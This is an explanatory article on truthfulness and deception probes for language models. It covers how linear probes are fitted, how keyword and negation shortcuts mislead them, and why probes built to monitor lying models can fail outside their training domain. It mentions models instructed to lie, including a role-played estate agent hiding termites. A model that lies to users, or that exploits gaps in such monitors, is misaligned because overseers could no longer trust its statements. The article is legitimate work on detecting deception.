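# Keyword shortcuts in truthfulness probes trained on a single domain

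## What a truthfulness probe is and what counts as a shortcut

A truthfulness probe, or truth probe, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know, hoping it will also work on statements whose truth they don't know. This can fail if the true statements in the training set happen to share a word, a phrase or a habit of wording that the false ones mostly lack, because the probe can then score well by detecting the wording. Machine-learning researchers call such an unintended way of getting the right answer a shortcut. Shortcuts are easy to miss because they mostly give the right answer on statements like those in the training set.

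People want such probes because a model's text is weak evidence of how the model arrived at it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. Its stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached the recommendation, and the employer can't tell from the text. The problem is worse when nobody can check the answer independently, or when a model has learned to deceive. Cooney (2026) writes in *Did you lie?* that a robust lie detector would make auditing, monitoring and investigation after the fact possible.

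### Building the probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Information travels only forward through the text, so an activation early in the sentence "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" can't contain information from the word "Vietnam". To study how the model processed the whole claim, researchers have to use activations from the end of it.

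Azaria and Mitchell (2023) were early to train a classifier on these activations to estimate whether a statement is truthful, and the basic method has changed little since. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements from templates ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), ran them through Meta's openly available LLaMA-2 models, and recorded the activation at the final punctuation mark, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They fitted a probe on a random 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up, fitting probes to the final token's activation one layer at a time, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. For longer replies, one can average the activations over all the tokens instead of using just one.

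Training changes only the probe's parameters and leaves the language model frozen, as *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for sabotage and deception, explains. The probe has no access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare its task to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

Developers train language models to predict text, so it isn't obvious that activations should carry information about truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, a model that separates true from false will predict the next words better. But the same activation also carries the topic, grammar and particular words of the sentence, and a probe can draw on any of these.

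Most truth probes are linear. They compute a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The vector w is the probe direction, and the score says how far along that direction the activation lies. A positive score counts as "true", a negative one as "false".

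Two ways of choosing w are common. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and finds the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training statements, where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. This penalty is close to zero for a statement far on the correct side and keeps growing as a statement moves further onto the wrong side. The difference of class means requires no search, because w is just the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

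Truth enters both formulas only through the labels, which divide the activations into two groups. Any feature that differs between the groups can affect w, including the presence of a word.

### AUROC

A probe's accuracy depends on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false", so researchers often report a number that needs no cut-off. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For a truth probe the positive examples are the true statements. To work it out by hand, one pairs every true statement with every false one and counts the pairs in which the true statement has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Five true statements and two false ones make ten pairs:

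| Scores of the true statements | Scores of the false statements | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4, 7 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 | 4, 7 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 7 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

An AUROC of 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and a probe with no information about truth would score near 0.5, the level of chance. This probe's score of 0.1 means that it ranks the statements almost exactly backwards. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, notes that reversing a score with AUROC a gives 1 − a, so flipping this probe's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.9. Something in the activations still correlates with truth on those statements, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned.

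*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, points out that a probe with a high AUROC may still catch little deception when false alarms must be rare. For example, a lie detector might score three of 100 honest replies above all 100 lies and the other 97 below all of them. Its AUROC would be 0.97. But if the operator tolerated at most two false alarms, the cut-off would have to be above every lie's score, and the detector would catch none of the lies.

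### What the score might be tracking

A probe that scores well on the test statements could be tracking at least four things: whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether the model is being honest, or a surface feature of the text that accompanies one of these in the training data. The first two differ wherever the model is mistaken.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates truth, belief and honesty by comparing the ground truth, the model's belief, and what the model states when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. For practical purposes, "belief" means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. Accuracy is agreement between belief and ground truth, and honesty is agreement between statement and belief. A model that consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia states a falsehood honestly when it tells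 a user "Sydney". If the same model is told to mislead the user and answers "Canberra", it states a truth dishonestly. A probe for truth and a probe for honesty should classify each reply in opposite ways.

Probes that target the model's conduct are called lie probes or deception probes, and their labels depend on more than the statement. In the lie-detection data that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) draws on, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly, so the label can't be assigned from the reply alone. Deception is also broader than lying. Berger (2026) argues in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that a model may mislead someone without stating anything false, and there is no particular reason to expect a truth probe to flag that.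 A finding about deception probes therefore doesn't carry over to truth probes without further argument, even when both use the same formula.

The properties that can coincide with truth in training data are harder to list. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) name three: how likely the text is according to the model, whether a reply complies with the instructions, and whether it agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their datasets to distinguish true statements from widely believed ones. Herrmann and Levinstein think some of this overlap is unavoidable, because researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to label training statements, and for such facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by the scientific community".

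Jayabahu uses the term perfect aliasing for the case where two labels agree on every training example. Training a probe on one label is then the same calculation as training it on the other, with the same inputs and the same resulting w. Neither the training data nor more careful fitting can show which label the probe measures.

### Shortcuts, and an invented dataset

A single word is a cruder correlate of truth than belief or compliance, which makes the mechanism easier to see. A domain is a set of examples that share topic, wording and format, such as statements about the locations of cities. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in one dataset but fails in others. It is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut exists only when a probe uses the feature. In a keyword shortcut, the feature is the presence of a particular word or short phrase.

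This sense of "shortcut" comes from broader work on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, and contrasts them with the intended solution. In its toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. A person would go by shape, but position works just as well on those pictures.

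Here is a counterpart for truth probes. The dataset is invented, and nobody has run a probe on it. It contains 200 short statements about geography, 100 true and 100 false. Perhaps whoever compiled it copied most of the true ones from an encyclopaedia, with its phrasing intact ("Lima is officially the capital of Peru"), and made up most of the false ones in plainer words ("Lima is the capital of Chile"). The word "officially" ends up distributed like this:

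| | With "officially" | Without "officially" |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 90 | 10 |
| False statements | 10 | 90 |

A rule could ignore geography and call a statement true if it contains "officially" and false otherwise. This rule is right about 90 of the 100 true statements and 90 of the 100 false ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Its AUROC is also 0.90. Of the 10,000 pairs of one true and one false statement, it ranks 8,100 correctly and 100 wrongly, and the other 1,800 are ties that count half.

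The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a classifier on examples it didn't see in training. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but it doesn't expose the word rule. If the compiler sets aside a random 40 of the 200 statements, those 40 will on average contain 18 true statements with the word and two without, and 18 false statements without the word and two with it. The word rule gets 36 of the 40 right, again 90%, because the wording follows the same pattern in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that no test on data from the same distribution can distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

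The held-out statements in this example contain a little evidence of whether the probe tracks truth or the word "officially". In about four of them the word and the truth disagree, so the word rule gets every one wrong, while a probe that tracked truth would get them right. But the overall accuracy hides these statements, and a researcher would only think to check them separately if they already suspected "officially". With perfect aliasing, there would be no such statements.

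Even a probe that reached 98% accuracy on the held-out statements could rely heavily on the word, because the word and the truth push its score in the same direction in nine statements out of ten. It would have to use something else as well, since the word alone can't produce that accuracy.

The difference shows only on statements with a different pattern of wording. If no statement contains "officially", the word rule labels all of them false and is right half the time in a balanced set. If the pattern reverses, so that the word appears in 10 of 100 true statements and 90 of 100 false ones, the rule's accuracy drops to 10% and its AUROC to 0.1. A confounder test is a test set built so that a suspected feature conflicts with truth. Designers can also break the association beforehand. When Marks and Tegmark generated false statements about cities, they drew each wrong country in proportion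 to its frequency among the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" would not be disproportionately likely to be true.

People have little need for a probe in the domain it was trained on, because they could already check the statements there in order to label them. They need one for answers they can't check, perhaps from a model trained to sound authoritative. The word rule's 10% error rate could be tolerable if the probe were only used in its own domain, but when people can't check the answers, they have no way to catch the mistake if a probe that relies on "officially" gives a high truth score to a false claim worded that way.

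## How single-domain training ties a word to the label "true"

A word can influence a truth probe only through the activations the probe takes as input. Suppose the probe uses the activation at the final full stop of "Lima is officially the capital of Peru". In each layer, attention takes a weighted sum of the vectors at earlier tokens, including "officially", multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the full stop's own vector. If "officially" gets some of the weight, it shifts the full stop's activation. This may not happen for every word, but models are trained to predict the next token, and earlier wording helps with that. If a probe instead averages activations over all tokens, the word affects its input even without attention, because the word's own activation is part of the average.

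If "officially" shifts activations in much the same way from one sentence to the next, the word's presence is linearly readable, meaning that projecting an activation onto the direction of the shift gives a good guess at whether the word occurred. Truth may also be linearly readable from the same activation, along a different direction.

The fitting procedure then chooses a single direction w. Logistic regression can do this by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights, often zero, and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the average penalty. If the weights start at zero, the first step moves w along the average of y·h, where h is a statement's activation and y is its ±1 label. When the classes are the same size, this average is half the difference between the class means. In the invented geography dataset, "officially" occurs mostly in true statements, so the shift it causes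 in the activations doesn't cancel out of the average, and w picks up a component along the word's direction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two is enough to work out what the word costs. Let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, in equal numbers, and let z be +1 for statements with the word and −1 for statements without it. In training, z = y in 90% of cases. The two coordinates of the activation are

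x₁ = y + ε₁

x₂ = 2z + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The first coordinate carries truth and the second carries the word, which moves its coordinate twice as far.

Among true statements, x₁ averages 1 and z averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so x₂ averages 1.6. Among false statements, x₁ and x₂ average −1 and −1.6, so the difference of class means is (2, 3.2). Only the ratio of the weights matters when the threshold is zero, so this is the same probe as (1, 1.6).

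Linear discriminant analysis, another standard method, also accounts for each coordinate's variance within a class. When the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, as they are here, it weights each one in proportion to its difference of means divided by its within-class variance. That variance is 1 for the truth coordinate. For the word coordinate it is 2.44, with 1 from the noise and 2² × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44 from the statements that break the pattern. The weights are therefore proportional to (1, 1.6/2.44), or about (1, 0.656).

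Both probes have a threshold of zero, midway between the class means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses the same midpoint rule for a difference-of-means truth probe on medical questions.

To find the accuracies, let a be the weight on the word coordinate. A true statement has an average score of 1 + 2a if it contains the word and 1 − 2a if it doesn't, and in both cases the standard deviation is √(1 + a²). The probability of a correct answer is then

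Φ((1 + 2a)/√(1 + a²)) when the word agrees with truth,

Φ((1 − 2a)/√(1 + a²)) when it disagrees,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. By symmetry, the same holds for false statements. Discriminant analysis gets 97.3% right when word and truth agree and 39.7% when they disagree. For the difference of means, the figures are 98.7% and 12.2%. The accuracy in any domain is a weighted average of the two, so discriminant analysis scores 0.9 × 97.3% + 0.1 × 39.7% = 91.6% in training.

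| Probe | Word agrees with truth in 90% of cases (training) | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth coordinate only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 91.6% | 68.5% | 45.5% |
| Difference of means | 90.0% | 55.4% | 20.8% |
| Word coordinate only | 88.2% | 50.0% | 11.8% |

In the training domain, a truth-only probe, which ignores the word, would score 7.5 percentage points lower than discriminant analysis, because nine out of ten training statements that contain the word are true. The discriminant probe outperforms the truth-only probe as long as the word agrees with truth in more than about 77% of cases. For the difference of means, the threshold is about 83%.

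The two fitted probes are only 1.6 points apart in training, so a test on held-out statements from the same domain would give little reason to prefer one over the other. When the word agrees with truth in 10% of cases, they are almost 25 points apart. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that, in practice, linear probes for a range of concepts also often reach high accuracy while depending heavily on spurious correlations.

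### How the fitting method sets the word's weight

Many probes fall between these two solutions because researchers add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out its effect for ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares and penalises the sum of the squared weights. They describe the activations by their principal components, directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The weight on each one is

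covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. With no penalty, the fit divides by the variance. With a very large penalty, the variance hardly matters and the weights follow the covariance.

In the worked example, ridge regression on the ±1 labels therefore moves from one probe in the table to the other as the penalty grows, and the probe relies more on the word. With r = λ/n, the word's weight is 1.6(1 + r)/(2.44 + r) times the weight of truth. This ratio is 0.656 with no penalty, 0.93 at r = 1 and 1.41 at r = 10, and it approaches 1.6 as r increases further.

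Some evidence of the same sensitivity comes from a real truth probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a logistic-regression truth probe reached 98% to 100% training accuracy at every penalty strength tried, including no penalty. But the features it relied on were not well defined without a fixed penalty, so the researchers left the probe out of their main experiments.

A weak penalty replaces one risk with another, so the penalty shouldn't simply be dropped. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. Emneby and colleagues warn that, without a penalty, dividing this covariance by a tiny variance can give the direction a large weight. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with a probe for people's birth years. Editing the activation along the unpenalised probe's direction left the squared error between the model's predicted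 decade and the intended one at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Editing along the best penalised direction reduced it to 7.1. This tested whether the model uses a direction, and the target was birth year, so it doesn't show how a truth probe would transfer.

Fitting a probe also can't fully make up for gaps in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues treat their comparison of truth and lie probes mainly as a comparison of training sets, because the probes differ most in what they were trained on.

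### When truth alone would be enough

In the worked example, the truth coordinate is noisy, and the word supplies some of the missing information. A probe might ignore the word if truth separated the training statements perfectly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a case where this happens. One feature equals the label exactly, and a second agrees with it most of the time, so the data form four points at the corners of a rectangle. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples, gives the second feature no weight, because tilting the boundary to use that feature would bring it closer to the examples where the feature and the label disagree. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the max-margin solution on separable data if it trains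 for long enough, so the result also matters for ordinary probes.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a max-margin probe can use a correlated feature even when the intended feature predicts every label. The proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. The activations are fixed, centred at zero, and split cleanly into features that the concept causes and other features. A linear boundary on the concept's features separates the two classes perfectly.

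The last condition concerns the hardest examples, the margin points closest to the boundary of a max-margin probe trained only on the concept's own features. If other features also separate those few examples by label, a max-margin probe trained on all the features gives those features some weight, even if they don't predict the label anywhere else.

An invented example shows how this could happen with truth and a word. Suppose the true statements with the word are obscure facts with values near zero on the truth coordinate, while the true statements without it are well-known facts with large values. The false statements mirror them.

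| Statement | Truth coordinate | Word coordinate | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, with the word | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| True, without the word | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| False, without the word | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| False, with the word | −4 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Both weight vectors have length 1, so the size of each score is the distance from the boundary. Both probes classify every training example correctly, but the truth-only probe has a margin of 1 and the tilted probe has a margin of 2, so max-margin training selects the tilted one. An obscure true statement without the word, at (1, −2), then scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the tilted probe labels it false.

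Kumar and colleagues' proof generalises the tilt by rotating the truth-only weight vector a small angle θ towards the word's direction, keeping its length the same. The contribution from truth is multiplied by cos θ, a fractional loss of about θ²/2, while the contribution from the word grows in proportion to θ. For small angles the gain is larger than the loss, so every margin point moves away from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so they can move slightly closer without reducing the margin. When truth occupies a single dimension, the condition on the margin points is necessary as well as sufficient. If truth is spread over several dimensions, a probe might use the word even where the condition fails.

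The condition is plausible when most true statements contain the word, because a larger group has more chances to include harder cases. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting imbalance a geometric skew. They express it as a ratio r, which compares the lengths of two weight vectors that use only the intended features. The numerator is the length needed to separate the exceptions with a fixed margin, and the denominator is the length needed to separate all the examples. If the intended features predict the label perfectly, and the spurious feature takes the values ±1 and is independent of them given the label, then the spurious feature's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. At r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. At r = 0.9, it is at most about 0.11. A stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions, which made r smaller in their experiments on images.

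Training time is a separate problem. Even in the four-point case, gradient descent first moves towards the difference of class means, which includes the spurious feature. Later steps remove it, but Nagarajan and colleagues show that its relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve it. They tested this on image classifiers by copying the examples that follow the pattern until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, even though copying moves no point closer to the boundary. These results come from image classifiers, so the size of either effect in a truth probe still has to be measured.

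### Why removing the word can damage the truth signal

An obvious remedy is concept erasure, which removes the directions from which a property can be read linearly. Here, that means removing the word's direction from the activations before training the truth probe. Some methods find the directions to remove by training a second probe for the word. Kumar and colleagues' result applies to that probe too, because it can use truth to predict the word when the two are correlated in the training data.

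The worked example shows the damage. A difference-of-means probe for the word has weights (0.8, 2), because the average of y is 0.8 among statements with the word and −0.8 among the rest. Removing that direction leaves one coordinate:

x₁ − 0.4x₂ = y − 0.8z + noise

The erasure appears to work in the training data, where this coordinate has no correlation with the word, because z's negative weight in the formula cancels the word's correlation with truth. That cancellation depends on the 90% pattern. In a domain with a different pattern, the word would be readable from the coordinate again, and it would count against truth. Even in the training data, the sign of this coordinate gives the right label only 61% of the time, compared with 84% for the original truth coordinate.

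Kumar and colleagues found this kind of damage in experiments, though none of their tasks was truth detection. In one, a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to be removed was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never", which often accompany contradictions. The classifier had been trained not to use those words, so a sound removal method would have left it unharmed. But repeatedly projecting out the directions found by a probe eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every correlation above zero that they tried between the words and the contradiction label.

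Stopping early did not solve the problem. On a synthetic text task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had already become more sensitive to the unwanted concept when its accuracy began to drop. A second approach, which trains the representation to defeat the probe, left much of the unwanted information in place. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other probe-based removal methods will fail in similar ways, but they analysed only these two.

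The method for building a clean comparison probe suggests a safer procedure, which is to hold the correlated label constant. Training the word probe only on true statements would make the difference of means in the worked example (0, 4), which is the word's direction alone. This requires enough true statements without the word, and someone has to suspect the word first.

### Why some features win over others

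Much of the difference-of-means probe's accuracy loss in the worked example comes from the factor of 2 in the word coordinate. Halving that coordinate, noise included, doesn't change how much information it carries about the word. Discriminant analysis then doubles the coordinate's weight, so its predictions stay the same. The difference of means halves the weight, so the word's contribution to the score falls to a quarter. When the word agrees with truth in 10% of cases, this raises the probe's accuracy from 20.8% to 61.2%. The weight this method gives a feature depends on how far the feature moves the activation as well as how reliably it predicts the label.

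*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalised logistic regression and max-margin classifiers also prefer features that vary widely, because such features need only a small weight to change the score, and a small weight incurs a small penalty. The paper proposes whitening the activations first, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance.

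They tried this on synthetic data much like the worked example, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was five times the scale of the intended one. Both features had little noise, and the data contained many irrelevant coordinates. They derived the weights that a whitened max-margin probe approaches as the dataset and the number of irrelevant coordinates grow. The ratio of the spurious feature's weight to the intended feature's is the same as for linear discriminant analysis. At their settings it is about 0.4%, whereas the difference of means would give the spurious feature four times the intended feature's weight. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect on test data without the correlation, provided there were fewer irrelevant coordinates than examples.

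Whitening helps when the spurious feature varies more than the intended one. If the activations varied more with truth than with the word, equalising the variances would remove truth's advantage. Whitening can also amplify uninformative directions with low variance, much like dropping the penalty, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the variance estimates before dividing by them.

Experiments on "feature strength" suggest that truth often affects activations less than a competing feature does. Experimenters working with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, built training sets in which two features of a passage always coincided, then tested which one the classifier had learned. In one case, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. That result came from fine-tuning, which changes the language model's own weights, and not from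 a probe, but the experimenters also trained linear probes on the unmodified model in parallel experiments.

One study compared 37 features in 663 pairs and estimated each feature's strength as a single number from its contests with the others. The stronger feature won 96.5% of the probe contests left out of the estimate and 92.4% of the fine-tuning ones. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while whether a passage made false claims was among the weakest. Making the losing feature more obvious, for example by putting a lie in every sentence, reversed only one of the 663 probe contests.

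A feature's strength in the probes closely followed how far it moved the average activation. The worked example suggests why. When two features coincide in training, the difference of means is the sum of their shifts. If the shifts add, the score on a passage where the features conflict is proportional to the squared length of one shift minus the squared length of the other. The feature with the larger shift therefore determines the sign of the score, even though both features predicted the training labels equally well.

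How far this extends to single keywords is less clear. Words and other marks that the experimenters planted in the text influenced fine-tuning more than their effect on the average activation would suggest. A word that occurs once in a long passage may barely change the average activation over all the passage's tokens. It would probably have a larger effect on the average in an eight-word statement, or on the activation at a final token that attends to it. The evidence is also preliminary, because AI systems did most of the work, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

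In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on reports about insider trading. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.71. When they restricted the probe to a small set of principal components, about 15 on average, and still fitted its weights on the role-playing data, the AUROC rose to about 0.93. This suggests that the activations contained useful information the ordinary probe missed, but the procedure isn't a method for an unseen domain because choosing the components required labelled insider-trading examples. Choosing the components with the most variance gave much worse results, and choosing the ones that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than the ordinary probe. Yoo and Skapars think those heavily weighted components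 encode surface features of the role-playing data, based on the texts that scored highest and lowest on them, but they haven't tested this by intervening on the model.

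## Single words that reverse or capture a truth probe

The best-documented failure of real truth probes involves the word "not", which was missing from their training data. In linguistics, a statement's polarity is affirmative if it says that something is so, and negated if it uses a word such as "not" to deny it.

### Adding "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, to classify statements about several topics as true or false. Its accuracy was high on a topic left out of training, so it can't have relied only on words specific to one topic. But all its training statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that the approach failed on negated statements. They concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not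 beyond it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Boston is in the United States" and tested them on negated statements like "The city of Boston is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Yet the layer 8 probe was nearly perfect on unseen affirmative statements.

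This reversal differs from an ordinary keyword shortcut because ignoring the word "not" is enough to cause it. No training statement contained "not", so nothing in the fitting procedure favored giving the word a weight. A probe that responds only to whether the city and the country belong together correctly gives "Boston is in Australia" a low score, but it gives the true statement "Boston is not in Australia" the same low score. It ranks every false negated statement above every true one, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0. A probe that responded only to the presence of "not" would give every negated statement the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

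Marks and Tegmark call this kind of feature "close association", and they built datasets in which it conflicts with truth. Their city dataset has 1,496 statements, one true and one false for each city, and a second version inserts "not" into every statement. They did the same with Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'"). A sentence that pairs a city with its own country is also more predictable, so they measured how strongly truth correlates with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement:

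| Dataset | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The negative correlations arise because the model still treats "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

A truth probe might therefore be detecting likely text. To check this, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages and end each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They trained probes to tell the two endings apart and tested them on the true and false statements. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements, but they did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

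The results were less clear when Marks and Tegmark tried to change the model's answers. They asked it to label Spanish statements TRUE or FALSE while adding a probe direction to its activations. On their scale, 0 means this had no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from affirmative city statements scored 0.77, and adding negated city statements to the training data raised this to 0.85. But the direction learned from likely and unlikely endings still scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, and they list the result among their open questions.

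Training on both versions of the city statements also made the probes more accurate on other datasets, largely because they improved on the negated Spanish statements. Adding opposite statements helped even without the word "not". Probes trained on "x is larger than y" improved when Marks and Tegmark added "x is smaller than y", although most of the test statements weren't about numbers. Their explanation is that a feature such as close association predicts truth in one half of the data and falsehood in the other, so training on both halves reduces its influence.

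### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, express this idea as a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. For a single city, the formula gives four cases:

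| Statement | τ | p | τp | Shift from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Bhopal is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Bhopal is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

In these sentences, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". These four kinds of statement are therefore not enough to distinguish the flipping direction from a direction for close association.

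The formula explains why affirmative training data are not enough. When p is always +1, τ and τp are the same number on every example, which is another case of perfect aliasing. The averages of the true and false activations differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and however many affirmative statements one collects, they reveal only the sum. A difference-of-means probe uses that sum as its direction. Among negated statements the averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is proportional to

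(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score, and the probe performs close to chance. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly, but when the vectors are perpendicular, the gap between the average scores is smaller than for affirmative statements. The same comparison of squared lengths determined which of two coinciding features would dominate in training.

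Negated statements provide the second equation needed to solve for t_G and t_P separately. Adding the two differences, 2(t_G + t_P) and 2(t_G − t_P), gives 4t_G, and subtracting them gives 4t_P. If the training set contains equally many affirmative and negated statements, with truth balanced in both, a difference-of-means probe does this addition automatically, so t_P cancels out.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares from statements on six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The flipping direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Their main results come from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, but they found similar pairs of directions in five other models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

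Bürger and colleagues also looked for further directions. After removing the differences between topics and averaging the true and false statements within each dataset, they found that two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance. In the unprocessed activations, the same two components accounted for only about 10% of the variance, so most of the variation there has little to do with truth. Adding German translations and sentences containing "and" or "or" did not produce a third component of comparable size. They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, because other kinds of statement might reveal more.

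Including negated statements doesn't remove every risk of training on a single topic. When Bürger and colleagues projected both directions out of the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The activations evidently contain a feature that tracks truth for cities but not for other topics, and a probe trained only on cities could use it regardless of the mix of affirmative and negated statements. To limit this risk, Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of statements from every topic.

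Their classifier fits logistic regression to each statement's position along t_G and along a separate direction for polarity. It includes polarity because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. Ordinary methods did about as well on left-out topics when they too were trained on both polarities. Their classifier was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression and 92.2% for the difference of means.

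The methods differed more in a test of lie detection. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent who wants to sell a house with termites, and the classifiers, still trained only on factual statements, had to sort 49 clear lies from 55 clearly honest replies. Bürger and colleagues' classifier got 93.8% right and logistic regression 79%. The model mostly lied in the scenarios that gave it an incentive, so a classifier might have detected the incentive instead of the lie. To check this, Bürger and colleagues looked at the honest replies that the model gave despite an incentive. Their classifier got 82% of these right on average over repeated training runs, but there were only six such replies, too few to tell which it had detected.

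When cities were the left-out topic, the general direction ranked the affirmative city statements perfectly, but the classifier still labelled about 200 false ones as true. These were its only errors on those statements, and they occurred because the cut-off it had learned from the other topics was wrong for cities.

### How the effect of "not" depends on the layer and the model

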